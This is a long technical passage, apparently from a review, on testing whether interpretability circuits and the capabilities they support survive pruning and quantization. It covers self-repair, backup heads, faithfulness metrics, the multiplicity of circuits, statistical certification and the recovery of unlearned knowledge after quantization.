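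Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, reports a similar difference in factual recall. Venkatesh tested each of three Pythia models on the facts that model recalled correctly and on the easier facts that all three recalled correctly. For each set, Venkatesh disabled attention heads one by one until the model lost 80% of its accuracy. In Pythia-6.9B, this took 4 heads on the 357 facts the model recalled but 93 on the 84 shared facts, and the most important heads also differed. A circuit found on the easy facts would be a poor guide to how this model recalls harder ones.

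The size of that difference is uncertain. Disabling layer 16 reportedly removed all of Pythia-6.9B's accuracy on its own facts, yet disabling any single layer removed no more than 30% on the shared ones. Both figures can be correct only if the first, larger set excluded the shared facts, and the paper doesn't say whether it did. In three Qwen2.5 models, the same heads mattered for both sets. Venkatesh attributes this to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values, but Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data.

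Patching limits which prompts can be used, because the clean and corrupted versions must have the same number of tokens. When Seth and colleagues built their refusal test from 334 prompts, their software discarded 69 for this reason. The circuit's score stayed the same when they paraphrased the requests and changed by only 0.05 when they reversed who did what to whom. But the software also rejected every variation that changed the length, so the test could not show whether the circuit works on them.

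The remedy is to divide the capability into templates and difficulty levels, and to test the circuit on each one in both the original and compressed models. Seth and colleagues offer a transfer score for this, the circuit's faithfulness on a related task divided by its faithfulness on the task used to find it. For IOI, the related task puts the names in a two-sentence context. Suppose the circuit scores 0.95 on ordinary prompts and 0.90 on the longer ones in the original model, but 0.94 and 0.55 in the compressed model. A test on ordinary prompts alone would miss the drop on the longer ones. Behavioural tests don't need prompts of equal length, as patching does, so they should cover the variations that patching can't.

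### Averages that hide failures

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.0 on each of 1,000 IOI prompts and zero on the corrupted versions. Its circuit has a logit difference of 3.4 on 900 of the prompts and −1.0 on the other 100. The circuit's average is 2.96, so its faithfulness is 0.99, even though it chooses the wrong name on a tenth of the prompts. If those 100 prompts all use the same template, the average hides the circuit's failure on a whole type of sentence.

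The published IOI circuit has a milder form of this weakness, since Miller and colleagues found that it matches GPT-2 small on average but not on many individual prompts. The effect of disabling a single component can also vary across inputs. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) disabled individual attention heads in Pythia-410M and recorded the effect on each of 5,000 tokens. Later components seemed to compensate for the loss of some heads on average, but the amount varied enormously between tokens, and on some tokens the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda didn't test whole circuits or compressed models, so their results are only indirect evidence of how often a circuit's average is misleading.

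The experimenter should record the circuit's score on every prompt and compare it with the whole model's. They can then report how often the two give the same answer, and include the result for the worst template as well as the average. Comparing the circuit's scores on the same prompts before and after compression shows where it got worse.

### How self-repair hides damage

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on unrelated prompts.

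One study compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is disabled and later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though disabling a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. When a middle layer was disabled, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation explained the most variance in the downstream changes at layer 23 of 32, where it accounted for 92%.

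Part of the compensation came from a later attention layer that contributed more. The rest came from late MLP layers, which normally suppress the top answer but did so less after the damage. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still contribute to it in GPT-2 small, as Wang and colleagues suspected.

Rushing and Nanda extended the result to single heads and ordinary text, using a million tokens for Pythia-1B and several other models. They define

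$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

where each Δ is the change after disabling the head. If a head adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, and disabling it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair across model families and sizes, but it was usually incomplete.

Some of this repair requires no backup. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the right answer's score and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. If compression ruins the head, the later component no longer subtracts anything, so the answer's score falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0.

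The model's final rescaling can also partly offset the removal of a helpful head. Before calculating the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size. Removing the head usually shrinks the stream, so the division leaves the remaining contributions larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they consider the figure rough. The effect also depends on the ablation method. For one head in Pythia-160M, rescaling amplified the rest of the stream on 91% of tokens when they replaced the head's output with activations from other text, and on all tokens when they replaced it with zeros.

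Self-repair in these experiments could therefore be partly a side effect of the unnatural activations that ablation creates. However, Gupta and colleagues also saw self-repair when they damaged heads by rounding their weights, which is closer to what compression does. They also tested the limits of self-repair by disabling retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL. With ten heads disabled, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. When they disabled many more, the heads' lost contributions added up to more than the model's original preference for the right name, but the model still preferred that name on average.

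### Spare capacity or standing opposition

Later studies disagree about whether "repair" is the right description. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the opposing forces are already present in the undamaged model, and that on IOI the heads it could test act as counterweights. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that during normal operation in five of seven model families, each layer tended to partly reverse what the previous layer had written, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between their outputs. The reversal was larger when the previous layer contributed more. If compression weakens one layer, the next layer's reversal should therefore weaken too, which would hide some of the damage.

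The effect was absent in GPT-2 and in Microsoft's Phi models. Researchers have studied circuits most closely in GPT-2, but its pattern of compensation may not be typical.

A compressed model's output can understate the damage to a main head, either because a backup head has taken over or because a head that normally counteracts the main head now does so less. Only the first uses up a reserve, since the counteracting head never was one. In both cases, the experimenter should compare each main head's direct effect in the original and compressed models, as well as the final answer.

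### Losing the backups

Compression can also damage the backups and leave the main heads intact. The backups contribute little to the answer while the main heads work, so the compressed model passes both the behavioural and faithfulness tests. But it is now less tolerant of further damage, such as from another round of quantization or fine-tuning. On other text, the loss may matter even without further damage. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup name-movers in GPT-2 small sometimes do the copying themselves in a more general sample of text.

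In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that disabling the three main name-movers together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. An experimenter who tests heads one at a time and adds up the effects would therefore underestimate the group's effect by almost half.

They also prove that no measurement of single components in the intact model can always identify a backup. A completely dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activations and gradients, and disabling either one changes nothing. They differ only after the main heads have stopped working. Gong and colleagues therefore score each candidate u by

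$$\text{growth}(u) = E(u \mid \text{main heads disabled}) - E(u \mid \text{main heads working})$$

where E is the size of the change in the model's output when u is disabled as well. Ranked this way, a documented backup came ahead of a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they first disabled three unrelated heads that caused similar damage, the figure was 40%, so the method depends on removing the right heads. The top of the ranking still included heads outside the documented set.

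A tester can stress-test both models by disabling their main heads. Suppose the original's logit difference falls from 3.0 to 2.7, while the compressed model's falls from 2.9 to 1.1. The two models had almost the same logit difference before the heads were disabled, but the compressed one has much less backup capacity. The main heads may contribute different amounts in the two models, so the tester should report both the direct effect each model lost and the final drop. Replacing the heads' outputs with activations from other prompts is better than replacing them with zeros, because zeros can exaggerate the rescaling effect.

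### Damage outside the circuit

The logit difference on IOI compares only two names. Suppose compression leaves the gap between "Mary" and "John" at 3.0 but raises the logits of other words, so that the probability of "Mary" falls from 49% to 5%. The circuit's score can stay the same even though the compressed model will nearly always write something else. Compression has damaged whatever makes the model predict a name at all, and patching doesn't test that part of the model.

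Pruning experiments by Seth and colleagues show how much performance on one task can diverge from general language ability. In each experiment, they removed 30% of the attention heads and MLP components from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using a different importance ranking to choose them. They then measured the model's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text. The unpruned model had an accuracy of 75.5% and a perplexity of 11.

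| Ranking used for pruning | Share of BoolQ accuracy retained | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor (estimated rise in loss) | 102.7% | 94 |
| IBCircuit | 98.6% | 156 |
| EAP-GP | 92.7% | 56 |
| EAP | 86.6% | 90 |
| EAP-IG | 57.1% | 36 |
| Random | 51.9% | 340,000 |
| CD-T | 50.2% | 1,407 |
| Magnitude (size of the weights) | 50.1% | 3,335 |
| Wanda | 50.1% | 13,000 |

Pruning with the IBCircuit ranking hardly changed the BoolQ score but made the model far worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity. Anyone who asked that model to explain its answers would probably notice the damage. Pruning with the EAP-IG ranking gave the lowest perplexity of any pruned model but lost nearly half of the BoolQ accuracy, so a good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on the other.

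A tester can catch this kind of damage by recording the probability of the right answer among all possible words and by letting the model write freely on some of the prompts. Ablation faithfulness also helps, because if it is far below patching faithfulness, as it was for the refusal circuit in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the behaviour depends on more than the circuit.

Testing two hybrid models can then locate the damage. One has the original weights inside the circuit and the compressed weights everywhere else, and the other has the reverse. If the first hybrid fails the task and the second succeeds, the damage lies outside the circuit. This works for quantization and for pruning without retraining, where the two sets of weights are still compatible.

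### What the score predicts

Seth and colleagues tested one version of the idea that a high faithfulness score predicts that a behaviour will survive compression. They measured the faithfulness of each ranking's circuit in the uncompressed model, then checked whether the more faithful circuits were better guides to what to remove.

Across ten rankings, those with higher patching faithfulness tended to retain less BoolQ accuracy after pruning (correlation −0.78, p = 0.010). A possible reason is that patching gives a low score to any component that does the same job on the clean and corrupted prompts. Pruning then removes that component completely, even if the model can't answer anything without it.

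The result is less solid than the correlation suggests. It comes from one model, one task and one random seed, and with only ten points, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.3 to −0.95. Seth and colleagues warn that this single case is not an estimate for models in general. In their wider set of experiments, the correlation changed sign between tasks.

BoolQ also makes the accuracy figures hard to interpret. About 62% of its answers are "yes", so a broken model that always answered "yes" would retain 82% of the original accuracy, and one that always answered "no" would retain 50%. The three lowest scores in the table almost exactly match the score for always answering "no". Part of the ranking could therefore reflect which answer each damaged model defaults to.

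For quantization, Seth and colleagues used each ranking to choose which components to keep at higher precision, and stored most of the other weights in 3 bits. They averaged 45 runs on two models into nine points, one for each ranking. Ablation faithfulness correlated with retained accuracy (+0.73, p = 0.031), but patching faithfulness had no significant correlation with it (+0.23, p = 0.55). They suggest that rounding errors affect a model more like zeroing activations than like swapping in activations from another prompt. They also note that quantization discards nothing outright, so a mistake in the ranking does less harm.

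Nine points are too few to establish that ablation faithfulness is the better predictor. The plausible ranges overlap heavily, from about 0.1 to 0.9 for the ablation correlation and from about −0.5 to 0.8 for the patching correlation. Seth and colleagues also measured faithfulness only before compression, so they didn't test whether a faithful circuit in the compressed model indicates that the capability survived. The experiment is still a good reason not to infer the effects of compression from a circuit score.

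Faithfulness can mislead even when used to choose between circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that the same search method had found for the same task. For one method, tested with zeros as replacement values, the more faithful circuit in some pairs did worse on new prompts, by an average of 11.75 percentage points. That average excludes the pairs that faithfulness ranked correctly, so it measures how large the mistakes were, not how often they happened.

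A stable ranking of neurons is not a reliable sign that a capability survived compression. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) tested several ranking methods and found that Wanda gave almost the same order every time, with a rank correlation of 0.9998, but was not the most faithful. Ranking neurons by their average activation was nearly as stable and failed badly when the researchers tested the neurons causally. A high rank correlation between an original and a compressed model may therefore mean only that the ranking method responds to very little. A direct check is to disable components in order from least to most important, then repeat the test in reverse. If the ranking is sound, the model should fail much sooner when the most important components are disabled first.

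### When the circuit guided the compression

Some compression methods use a circuit to decide what to protect. Gupta and colleagues cite Task-Circuit Quantization, a 2025 method that uses gradients to estimate how much the change in each weight from uniform rounding would affect a task. It keeps the weights with the largest estimated effects at 16 bits and rounds the rest. At 3.1 bits per weight, Llama-3-8B-Instruct kept 96% of its uncompressed score on the general exam MMLU, about 5 points more than with an established alternative.

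CircuitKIT, software by Seth and colleagues, applies the same idea to whole components. It removes those with the lowest circuit scores or keeps those with the highest at their original precision. In the pruning table, the gains appear to depend on the search method. IBCircuit did far better than random pruning, but the Taylor ranking, which doesn't use circuits, did slightly better than IBCircuit. For quantization, Seth and colleagues report only that protecting circuit components was not significantly worse than treating all components alike.

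If compression software keeps a circuit's weights at 16 bits to protect them, finding the circuit intact is weak evidence that the capability survived, because those weights would be unchanged even if the capability had been lost. The test still provides some evidence, since the circuit's inputs come from components that the software did compress. A behavioural test remains good evidence as long as its items weren't used to choose which weights to protect.

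The same problem arises if a team tries many compression settings and keeps the one with the best circuit score. Suppose 20 settings are equally good and each score has a standard error of 0.03. The best of the 20 scores will exceed the true value by about 0.06 on average, just by chance. The team needs to score the chosen setting on new prompts.

Retraining can create the circuit that the test then finds. Senthil Kumar removed the least important connections from a model in rounds, and after each round trained a small set of added weights until the remaining connections reproduced the original outputs. Across 32 combinations of task and model, the resulting circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than those EAP-IG found in the unmodified models. The same search without training gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32 combinations, so the training had changed how the models did the tasks.

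On IOI, the trained circuit had 24 heads, and researchers had already documented roles for 17 of them. Senthil Kumar describes the circuit as a part of the published mechanism that is sufficient for the task, not a full reconstruction. A small, faithful circuit in a pruned and retrained model could likewise come partly from the retraining.

An independent check searches the compressed model for the circuit from scratch, using different prompts and a different search method from those that guided the compression. The team can also compress a control copy of the model while protecting an equally large circuit for an unrelated task. If the circuit of interest scores just as well in the control copy, protecting it did little to improve its score in the main copy.

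### False alarms

The opposite error is to reject a compressed model because its old circuit failed the test, although the capability survives through another circuit. A model may have more than one circuit for a task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines this as two different circuits that each come within a small tolerance of the whole model's accuracy.

Self-repair makes false alarms more likely. If quantization ruins the name-mover heads and the backup heads take over, the model's answers stay right, but a circuit that includes only the main heads will fail the test. Adding the backup heads to the circuit before testing avoids this. Gong and colleagues took a circuit without backup heads and added the heads their method had found, which reduced their measure of the circuit's incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24.

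Some models are less able to perform a task another way when a component fails. When Venkatesh disabled the most important head for IOI in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit difference fell from 1.37 to −1.03, meaning the model preferred the wrong name. If compression damaged that head, other components probably could not compensate. A failed circuit test is more worrying in a model like this than in one that spreads the task over many heads.

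After a failed circuit test, the tester should first repeat the targeted behavioural test with more items and new templates. If the compressed model still does well, the stress test can show whether it has any margin left for further compression. The failure was a false alarm if the team only needs the model to give the same answers on inputs like those it tested. If the team plans to compress the model again, losing that margin is real damage, even if the model still answers every question correctly.

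A team can estimate both kinds of error by running the circuit test on copies it knows to be healthy or damaged. The healthy copies should be only lightly compressed and have passed a very large behavioural test. The team can make the damaged copies by, for example, adding noise to the name-movers and their backups until accuracy clearly falls. Suppose 95% of the healthy copies pass the circuit test, but so do 30% of the damaged ones. A pass then multiplies the odds that the capability survived by about 3.2, which would raise a 50% chance to 76%.

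## What these tests cannot establish

Avoiding all of these errors still leaves limits that better technique cannot remove. The most basic is that a model may have many circuits for the same task, so a team that shows one of them survived compression learns little about the others.

### Many circuits for one task

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* searches GPT-2 small for circuits that share as few edges as possible but each come within a small tolerance of the whole model's accuracy. It uses the gate-training method of Yu and colleagues, with an added penalty for reusing edges from circuits already found. To score a circuit, it sets every edge outside that circuit to zero.

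The paper reports two circuits for indirect object identification (IOI), both with 100% accuracy. One has 1,158 edges and the other 1,289, but they share only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Across nine tasks, the overlap ranged from 4.1% to 11.0%. The paper describes these overlaps as close to chance, but two random circuits the size of the IOI pair would overlap by about 1.9%, so the pair shares roughly twice as many edges as chance predicts. The two circuits also overlap more in components (64%) than in edges.

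Even without the penalty, two searches from different random starting points gave IOI circuits that overlapped by only 18.5%. If a team used this search method and found a 20% overlap between the original and compressed models' circuits, that result would not be evidence that compression had changed anything.

These results do not show that the second circuit can take over if compression destroys the first. When the researchers removed the first IOI circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46.2%, although about 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. Either the 96 shared edges were vital to the second circuit, or the rest of the model interfered with it. The tests show only that each circuit is enough for the task when everything else is set to zero. They do not establish the paper's claim that the model normally uses such circuits side by side.

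Judging a circuit by accuracy alone also accepts circuits that probably work differently from the model. The researchers found one with three edges that scored 86.7% on IOI. It sends the words through the first MLP layer to head 10.7, and then directly to the output. Wang and colleagues class head 10.7 as a negative name-mover, which lowers the score of the names it attends to. Nothing in the circuit directs the head's attention, so it presumably attends equally to every word and lowers the repeated name's score about twice as much as the other's. The paper does not test this explanation, but if it is right, the circuit only counts names and would fail on a prompt that mentions Mary more often than John.

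A stricter training objective narrows the range of circuits that edge pruning finds, but the result is still far from a unique circuit. The researchers also ran edge pruning several times with different random seeds. The two least similar IOI circuits overlapped by 6% when they trained it only to favour the right name, and by 34% when they trained it to match all of the model's output probabilities.

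The paper also argues mathematically that a model has so many possible circuits that some must have almost the same effect on its outputs, just as two people in a group of 400 must share a birthday. This argument is weaker than the experiments. In the proof's simplified description, GPT-2 small has 156 removable parts, so it has at most about 6 × 10⁴⁵ circuits of any one size. If the logit difference on each prompt can take, say, 100 distinguishable values, then 23 prompts allow 10⁴⁶ combinations, and no two circuits have to match. The counting also shows only that two circuits agree with each other, and the proof assumes that they agree with the whole model.

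### Many explanations for one network

It is possible to list every circuit in a tiny network, but not in a language model. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit by itself, and 85 reproduced the network's answers perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and kept every interpretation that fitted the neuron's activations. On average, each circuit had 536 valid interpretations.

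They also worked in the other direction, starting from two different ways to build XOR out of simpler gates. For each design, they looked for neurons that behaved like its gates when they swapped activations between inputs. They found 159 perfect matches in total, with some for each design. Two incompatible accounts of the components' roles can therefore pass the same interventions, which is a problem for tests of what components do as well as for tests of which components matter.

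The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the size of the hidden layers increased from two to five neurons. Training one network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, but going beyond four gates did not clearly reduce it further.

XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a small amount of added noise, so it rules out few explanations. A language task with thousands of varied prompts should rule out more. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are toys, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why. The low-overlap circuits in GPT-2 small suggest that the problem persists at that size.

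### Whether one circuit is enough

The original model may have had more than one circuit for the capability, so passing a test supports only the claim that a particular set of components still suffices on particular prompts, not that "the" circuit survived.

The team could fairly defend a modest claim about the tested prompts by saying that one sufficient circuit is all it needs. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view of this kind, on which an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict and control the system. This defence is less convincing when the team wants to predict behaviour on new inputs, which was the main reason for looking inside the model. Two circuits can agree on every test prompt and disagree elsewhere, and testing one of them does not show which will determine the model's answer to a new prompt.

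A reasonable precaution is to find several circuits in the original model that overlap little and test each in the compressed one. If nearly all remain faithful, the conclusion no longer depends on which circuit the search happened to find.

### What a finite experiment can certify

Even a claim about one specified circuit rests on a limited number of trials. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works out which claims about mechanism an experiment can settle and how many trials it needs.

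Suppose the claim is that swapping the outputs of certain heads changes the model's answer on more than 90% of prompts. The claim would be false for any model in which the true rate is 90% or less. What matters is how easily the experiment can tell the real model apart from the closest model for which the claim is false. He and colleagues call this the information distance:

$$D^* = \max_{w}\ \min_{\theta'}\ \sum_a w_a\,\text{KL}\left(P^a_{\theta}\,\|\,P^a_{\theta'}\right)$$

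Here θ is the real mechanism, θ′ is any mechanism that makes the claim false, and P gives the probabilities of the possible results of experiment a. The weights w are the shares of trials the experimenter gives to each kind of experiment. D* is the average evidence per trial against the closest θ′, under the best choice of w.

If D* is zero, no number of trials can reliably certify the claim. If it is above zero, a procedure that is sure to certify the claim eventually needs at least

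$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials on average, where α is the allowed probability of certifying a false claim and the logarithm is natural. With α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01, that is about 300 trials.

With a threshold of 90%, a D* of 0.01 corresponds to heads that change the answer on about 94% of prompts. If the heads change it on only 92%, the minimum number of trials rises to about 1,260, and at 91% it rises to about 5,200. When He and colleagues simulated such tests on a small recurrent network, their procedure took a little over four times the minimum number of trials. Compression can make the same claim much harder to certify. If a set of heads changed the answer on 99% of prompts in the original model and 91% in the compressed one, the minimum would rise from about 42 trials to about 5,200.

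The theory also makes precise the argument for looking inside a network. He and colleagues constructed two networks of noisy units, one with feedback loops and one that passes signals only forwards. For any input, both networks produce each possible output with the same probability after a fixed delay. D* is therefore zero for an experiment that sets the input and reads that output, and no number of trials can tell the networks apart. If the experiment also records a single internal unit, about 17 trials are enough to tell them apart with odds of 20 to 1.

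### Circuit sizes and certified claims

Networks can also perform equally well with circuits of different sizes. In a study by He and colleagues, 30 recurrent networks with six hidden units learned to report whether a string of digits contained an odd or even number of 1s, and all reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of units whose activations, when swapped, produced the swapped answer more than 90% of the time. This set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. These networks came from separate training runs, so the result does not show how often compression changes a circuit's size.

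The 90% threshold can make a tiny change look important. In GPT-2 small, the smallest sufficient set for IOI was three heads (7.9, 8.6 and 8.10), all of which Wang and colleagues class as S-inhibition heads. Swapping them changed the answer on 90.5% of prompts. If compression lowered that to 89.5%, the measured circuit would grow to four heads. A comparison of circuit sizes should therefore include these percentages.

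He and his colleagues then applied their method to seven instruction-tuned models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were IOI, naming capital cities and answering simple multiple-choice questions. Before each test, they recorded a claim, such as "at most three heads suffice", the threshold and the number of trials they expected to need. They certified 220 of the 223 claims they tested, using between 32 and about 45,000 trials for each.

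Showing that no smaller set of heads would suffice took much more computation. Ruling out each head on its own in a model took about 1,000 trials, and ruling out every pair took 100,000 to 300,000.

These certificates are more reliable than the usual practice of estimating a circuit's score and accepting a claim if the estimate supports it. In the GPT-2 models, when a claim was false by half a percentage point, the usual practice accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The certificates accepted no such claims in 3,600 tests.

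Each certified claim applied only to a stated distribution of prompts, and each trial used a new prompt from that distribution. A certificate for IOI sentences built from one set of templates does not cover other templates or longer stories. The researchers also swapped heads only at the last token and left the rest of the model running, so two or three heads may be enough to carry the answer at that point without being able to do the whole task alone.

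The largest of the seven models ran with 4-bit weights, so the method works on a quantized model. He et al. did not test the same model at full precision, so we cannot tell whether quantization changed the result.

### Changes outside the tested capability

A test of one capability cannot show that compression left everything else unchanged. Compression sometimes restores knowledge that developers deliberately removed. Unlearning means training a model further so that it loses particular knowledge, such as private data or copyrighted text, while keeping its other abilities. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that quantization can bring the knowledge back. Models trained with unlearning methods designed to protect their other abilities retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit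 quantization.

The table shows one of these methods, which the researchers used to remove the Harry Potter novels from a model. The first score measures how closely the model's continuations match the text of the novels. The second measures its answers about related material it was supposed to keep. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

| Version of the model | Reciting the novels | Knowledge to be kept |
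|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 66.9 |
| Before unlearning, 4-bit | 85.3 | 50.5 |
| After unlearning | 13.0 | 33.7 |
| After unlearning, 8-bit | 12.4 | 35.1 |
| After unlearning, 4-bit | 75.6 | 51.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | 74.5 |

At full precision, the unlearned model recites the novels no better than a model retrained without them, but its 4-bit version recites them almost as well as a 4-bit copy of the model before unlearning. A tester who checked only the knowledge score in the last column would see it rise from 33.7 to 51.3 and conclude that quantization had helped.

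Zhang and colleagues explain that these unlearning methods change the weights very little, so rounding often gives a weight the same stored value as before unlearning. In their example, the largest weight in a group is 200, which makes the steps 25 wide at 4 bits and about 1.6 wide at 8 bits. A change of 2 always alters the stored value at 8 bits, but at 4 bits it does so for only about 8% of weights, assuming they are spread evenly within the steps. *QUAIL* (2026) gives a similar explanation. GPTQ and AWQ, which choose the rounding more carefully, restored about as much knowledge of a set of news articles as plain rounding did.

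Later papers mostly accept the finding and try to prevent the problem. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) saw the same pattern in Llama-2-7B, with much more damage to unlearning at 4 bits than at 8. Others report unlearning methods that survive quantization better:

- *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent return of knowledge at either 4 or 8 bits.
- In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), the largest rise in any memorization score at 4 bits was 9.4 points, to 28.8. A 4-bit model retrained without the material scored 35.4 on the same measure.
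- In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026), the quantized models sometimes scored better on forgetting than the full-precision ones.

Each of these three papers tested its own method, so independent tests would be valuable. Together, the papers suggest that whether the knowledge returns depends on how developers removed it.

A test of IOI or the greater-than task would have detected none of this. A team can test both for capabilities that must remain and for knowledge and behaviour that must stay absent, but only the ones it thinks of. Measuring the total variation on varied text can show that something else changed, but not what.

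### Long tasks and large models

Circuit tests work best on tasks with a one-token answer and a fixed sentence structure. Zhou and colleagues chose factual recall partly because its fixed token positions make precise diagnosis easier. The three tasks He and colleagues used to test circuits in instruction-tuned models all had one-token answers.

Researchers have no agreed circuit for long reasoning. A model may write thousands of tokens to solve a difficult mathematics problem, and it can reach the right answer by many routes. Changing one activation may lead the model to choose a different word, which can change everything it writes afterwards. The changed run then no longer lines up position by position with the original, and patching requires that alignment. A single logit difference also cannot measure whether the whole solution is right.

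Kong and colleagues studied the Countdown number task, which is closer to multi-step reasoning, but did not claim to have found a complete circuit for it.

A team can still test individual steps, such as copying a number from an earlier line, but good results on the steps do not guarantee success on the whole task. If errors are independent, a compressed model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish a 1,000-step solution without a mistake only 37% of the time. The team therefore has to run the full task in both models.

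These studies are also limited by model size. He and colleagues tested models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, Zhou and colleagues tested models of up to 9 billion, and Gupta and colleagues damaged selected heads in a model with 12 billion. The quantized model GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion. These groups chose to test smaller models, which does not prove that larger ones cannot be tested.

Some claims take much more computation to test as models grow. A model with 336 attention heads has 56,280 pairs of heads, while one with 1,280 heads has about 819,000. He et al. tried to rule out every pair only in models with at most 200,000 pairs.

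### Proofs of performance

A certificate based on random trials always allows some chance of error. A mathematical proof could remove that chance for a precisely defined set of inputs. The simplest proof is to run the model on every input in the set. If a model reads four numbers, each with 64 possible values, a computer can check all 16.8 million or so inputs. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, which is too many to check.

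A compact proof covers many inputs at once by using knowledge of how the model works. For example, if a head always attends more strongly to larger numbers, a proof may be able to treat all lists with the same largest number together. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues developed this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), where they proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to output the largest number in a list. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful account of it gave tighter bounds.

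The main obstacle was that small errors accumulated with no pattern that a proof could use. Without a pattern, a proof must use the worst case for each error, and these worst cases add up through the model. Quantized models may be especially difficult to handle with proofs because rounding adds small errors to almost every weight.

He et al. cite related work by Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) that applies formal verification to circuits. Such verification proves that a property holds for every input in a region.

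A proof about the original model does not automatically apply to the compressed one, because the weights have changed. The team would have to check the proof again with the new weights, and the resulting bound might be too weak to use. For example, a proof that the compressed model is at least 40% accurate would not show that the capability had survived, even if the model's true accuracy were 99%.
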